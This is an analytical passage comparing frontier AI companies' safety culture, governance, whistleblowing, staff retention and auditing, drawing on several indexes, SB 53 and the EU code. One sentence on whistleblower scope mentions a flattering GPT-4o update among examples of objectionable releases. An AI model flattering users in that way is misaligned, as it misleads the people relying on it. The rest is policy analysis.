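Three criteria concern culture: whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether attention to risk is part of everyday work, and whether staff can speak up. Among the companies compared, Magic and Cohere are start-ups that build AI models, Naver is a South Korean internet company, NVIDIA makes AI chips, and G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi that doesn't fit well as either a stand-alone lab or a large technology company.

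| Company | Type | Leaders' commitment | Everyday practice | Speaking up | Culture overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI-first lab | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | AI-first lab at the time | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| OpenAI | AI-first lab | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Magic | AI-first lab | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Cohere | AI-first lab | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | AI unit | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
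| Microsoft | AI unit | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| Amazon | AI unit | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | AI unit | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | AI unit | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Meta | AI unit | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| G42 | Mixed | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on everyday practice, which SaferAI calls "risk culture". Three of the eight are AI-first labs and four are AI units, so low scores occur in both types. Scores for leaders' commitment also varied within both types. Anthropic, Amazon and xAI got 50 percent, while Meta, Google DeepMind and Cohere got 10 percent.

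xAI's second place is hard to reconcile with its tiny safety team and the late safety report for Grok 4. The company's 50 percent for everyday practice comes from a statement that it may survey employees about future developments in AI. NVIDIA earned its 75 percent with more substantial promises, including regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. But SaferAI did not check whether either company had kept its word.

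Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's score for leaders' commitment is partly based on the promise to stop, which it dropped in February 2026. Meta scored zero on speaking up, but has since promised to protect staff who report breaches of its framework.

Culture hardly affects the overall ranking. It counts for a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so a company that went from the worst possible culture score to the best would gain only 2.5 points.

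On governance as a whole, Anthropic scored 49 percent and OpenAI 35. The large companies scored lower, even though they have had boards, auditors and compliance departments for decades: Microsoft got 25 percent, Amazon 21, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. SaferAI suggests that they may have good arrangements that they left out of these documents. Microsoft got the highest mark for internal audit, 50 percent, while seven companies got zero. Google DeepMind lost points for replacing the names of its review councils with "appropriate governance function" in a later version of its framework.

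SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. A company advised by its raters was likely to score well, though this doesn't make the scores wrong.

### Two broader indexes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, not only on their frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including test results, press reports and survey replies. Seven outside experts then assigned letter grades. The index converts these to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them.

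| Company | Type | Overall score | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI-first lab | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | AI-first lab | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | AI unit | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | AI unit | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | AI-first lab | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | AI unit | 0.87 | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | AI-first lab until February 2026 | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
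| DeepSeek | AI-first lab, loosely | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | AI-first lab | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

Even Anthropic scored only a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasises another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development. The first two are AI-first labs and the other two are AI units, so neither structure prevented companies from weakening their promises.

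Four of the nine companies scored higher on whistleblowing than the rest, and company type made little difference among those four. None of the nine earned a point for checking for retaliation against the person who complained in the year after an investigation. This is a serious gap, because a company can easily wait a few months and then deny the person a promotion.

A company can also have a good policy and still treat critics badly. Meta's policy scored only slightly below OpenAI's, but the experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. But a complaint alone does not prove retaliation. The index lists a Google sales employee who said the company had punished her for reporting a manager, and a British tribunal dismissed all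 her claims. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October, too late to affect its grade.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that its method may undervalue safety culture. One of its indicators also gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and the five that answered have the highest scores. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because the experts can reward what companies report in their answers. The index is not fully independent of SaferAI's study, since it uses SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks.

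A third rating, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens to a model after release. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several.

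Meta's transparency score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. IBM, a technology company more than a century old, came first with 95, while xAI shared last place with 14. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Openness does not ensure safety, since a company could describe its training data in full and still release a dangerous model, but it would make the danger easier for outsiders to notice.

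### Averaging the scores by company type

The AI units appear to score higher on average than the AI-first labs in the *AI Safety Index*. The three units' scores add up to 4.20 and average 1.40. If xAI and DeepSeek count as AI-first labs, the six labs' scores add up to 7.27 and average 1.21. The difference of 0.19 is a little over half the step from a C to a C+.

But SpaceX had owned xAI for four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so xAI could count as an AI unit instead. Anthropic's high score also raises the labs' average considerably. The table shows how much these two companies affect the comparison.

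| Choice | AI-first labs | AI units | Which type is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI as an AI-first lab | 1.21 | 1.40 | AI units, by 0.19 |
| xAI as an AI unit | 1.32 | 1.21 | AI-first labs, by 0.11 |
| xAI as an AI-first lab, Anthropic left out | 0.92 | 1.40 | AI units, by 0.48 |
| xAI as an AI unit, Anthropic left out | 0.99 | 1.21 | AI units, by 0.22 |

Moving one company reverses the result, and leaving out another more than doubles the original gap. No company's behaviour changes between the rows.

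Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. There are 84 ways to pick three of the nine companies, and 30 of them (36%) give an average score of at least 1.40, the AI units' actual average.

The two groups also differ by country. Half of the AI-first labs in the index are Chinese or European, compared with one of the three units, and all four of these companies scored below 0.9. The averages therefore mix the effect of company type with the effects of national rules and of how much companies usually publish in each country. More cases would normally help, but only a dozen or so companies build models near the frontier. These companies are also not independent of each other, because they copy one another's policies and hire one another's staff.

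### Who stays and who leaves

Retention figures have an advantage over ratings in that companies do not write them about themselves. The most widely quoted come from the 2025 *State of Talent Report* by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It found that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio of moves from DeepMind to Anthropic against moves in the other direction was nearly eleven to one.

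SignalFire invests in start-ups and helps them recruit, using a database that tracks people's careers. Its report advertises that database, so SignalFire has a reason to publish striking figures, though this does not suggest that it invented them. Meta's figure also seems to cover the whole company, most of which does not work on frontier models.

Taken at face value, the figures show little difference between the two types of company. The two AI-first labs average 73.5 percent and the two platform companies' figures average 71 percent, while the gap within each pair is 13 or 14 points. The figures also predate Meta's expensive recruitment drive in the summer of 2025 and the departures from Google in 2026.

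Ratios of staff moves between companies also depend on company size. If 2 percent of the staff at each of two companies move to the other every year, the one with 4,000 employees loses 80 people and the one with 1,000 loses 20. That is a ratio of four to one in the smaller company's favour, although the two workforces are equally loyal. Anthropic was much smaller than its rivals in early 2025, so a ratio that does not adjust for size would exaggerate its appeal.

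People also stay for reasons unrelated to culture. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, its staff held shares that were rising quickly in value. In April 2025 *Business Insider* reported that DeepMind used noncompete agreements to stop some staff in Britain from working for a competitor for up to a year. California generally does not enforce such agreements, so researchers there can change employers more easily. A company where everyone agrees may also have excellent retention but very little internal criticism.

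Departures are more informative when several people in different jobs give the same reason and others can check it. The complaints about computing power at OpenAI's Superalignment team came close to this standard, because outsiders could compare them with the company's public pledge. Outsiders learn almost nothing from a generic farewell post, or from a count of departures that combines safety researchers with sales staff.

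It would help more to know how long safety staff stay compared with other researchers, and whether people who object to a launch still get promoted. An anonymous survey would include the people who stayed, and the Future of Life Institute suggests one in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

### What California and the European Union require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has regulated some internal safety arrangements at developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its strictest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million. A small AI unit inside a platform company therefore faces the full requirements at once, while a start-up could train an equally powerful model and be exempt from some of them until its revenue passes that limit.

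The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show its compliance another way.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
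|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for risk | Publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the company governs safety internally | Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking risk, and provide enough staff, money and computing power |
| Reporting channels | Large developers must let safety staff report anonymously and send them monthly updates on the investigation | Encourage staff to communicate and challenge decisions, and tell them every year about the whistleblower policy |
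| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities | No retaliation against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | None under the code itself; under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

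SB 53 deals well with one problem that SaferAI found, which is that xAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear explanation. Large developers must now review their frameworks at least once a year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. They must also share anonymous reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. That exception could be important at Meta, where the planned reporting procedure sends complaints to the chief AI officer.

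The California law's special whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may not qualify. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Objections to Meta's chatbot rules, the flattering GPT-4o update or Grok's image editor would probably have fallen outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law does, however, protect employees who report suspected crimes.

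The European code covers more of a company's internal organisation. Under it, leaders should set a good example, and the people who assess risks should have enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking. The code comes close to the three lines of defence because it separates the people who manage a risk from those who check their work. But a regulator will find it much easier to confirm that a company sent its annual email about whistleblowing than to find out whether employees are too afraid to use the policy.

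Neither set of rules gives the head of safety a veto, and SB 53 does not stop the executive who builds a model from also approving it. Both apply to AI-first labs and AI units, so they should gradually make their formal structures more similar. The effect will be weaker in China, which the Future of Life Institute says has no framework for protecting AI safety whistleblowers.

### Sending in auditors to examine culture

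Ratings, staff data and legal filings do not show outsiders what happens in the meeting before a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, would let independent experts see confidential records of how a company makes decisions, interview its staff and examine the whole organisation as well as its models.

The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors focus on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

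Culture changes more slowly than software, so auditors would examine it in depth periodically, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases. Automated checks would monitor things that change daily, such as how a model responds to users.

An auditor visiting a company could investigate questions that a reader of its safety framework cannot answer, however careful the scoring. Before Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules, an auditor could have asked each department that approved them how long it had spent on the document, whether anyone had objected to the passages about children, and what happened next. At OpenAI, an auditor could compare the company's evidence for the October dismissals with the three employees' account.

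Staff may not tell an auditor the truth, though, if they think their manager will recognise their words. A company could also coach the staff it puts forward for interview, so auditors would need to choose some interviewees themselves and speak to people who have left. An auditor who depends on the company's fees also has a reason to be lenient. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

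Some of its authors know the practical problems well, but their organisations could gain work or influence if governments adopted the plan. The lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now works at AVERI, which promotes AI auditing. Others come from METR and Apollo Research, which already test companies' models, and two are from SaferAI.

Governments have begun to move in this direction, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. Auditors who only compare a company's paperwork with its own framework will repeat much of what SaferAI did, with better access to documents. To learn about culture, they would need the right to interview testers in private, including those who had wanted to delay a launch.
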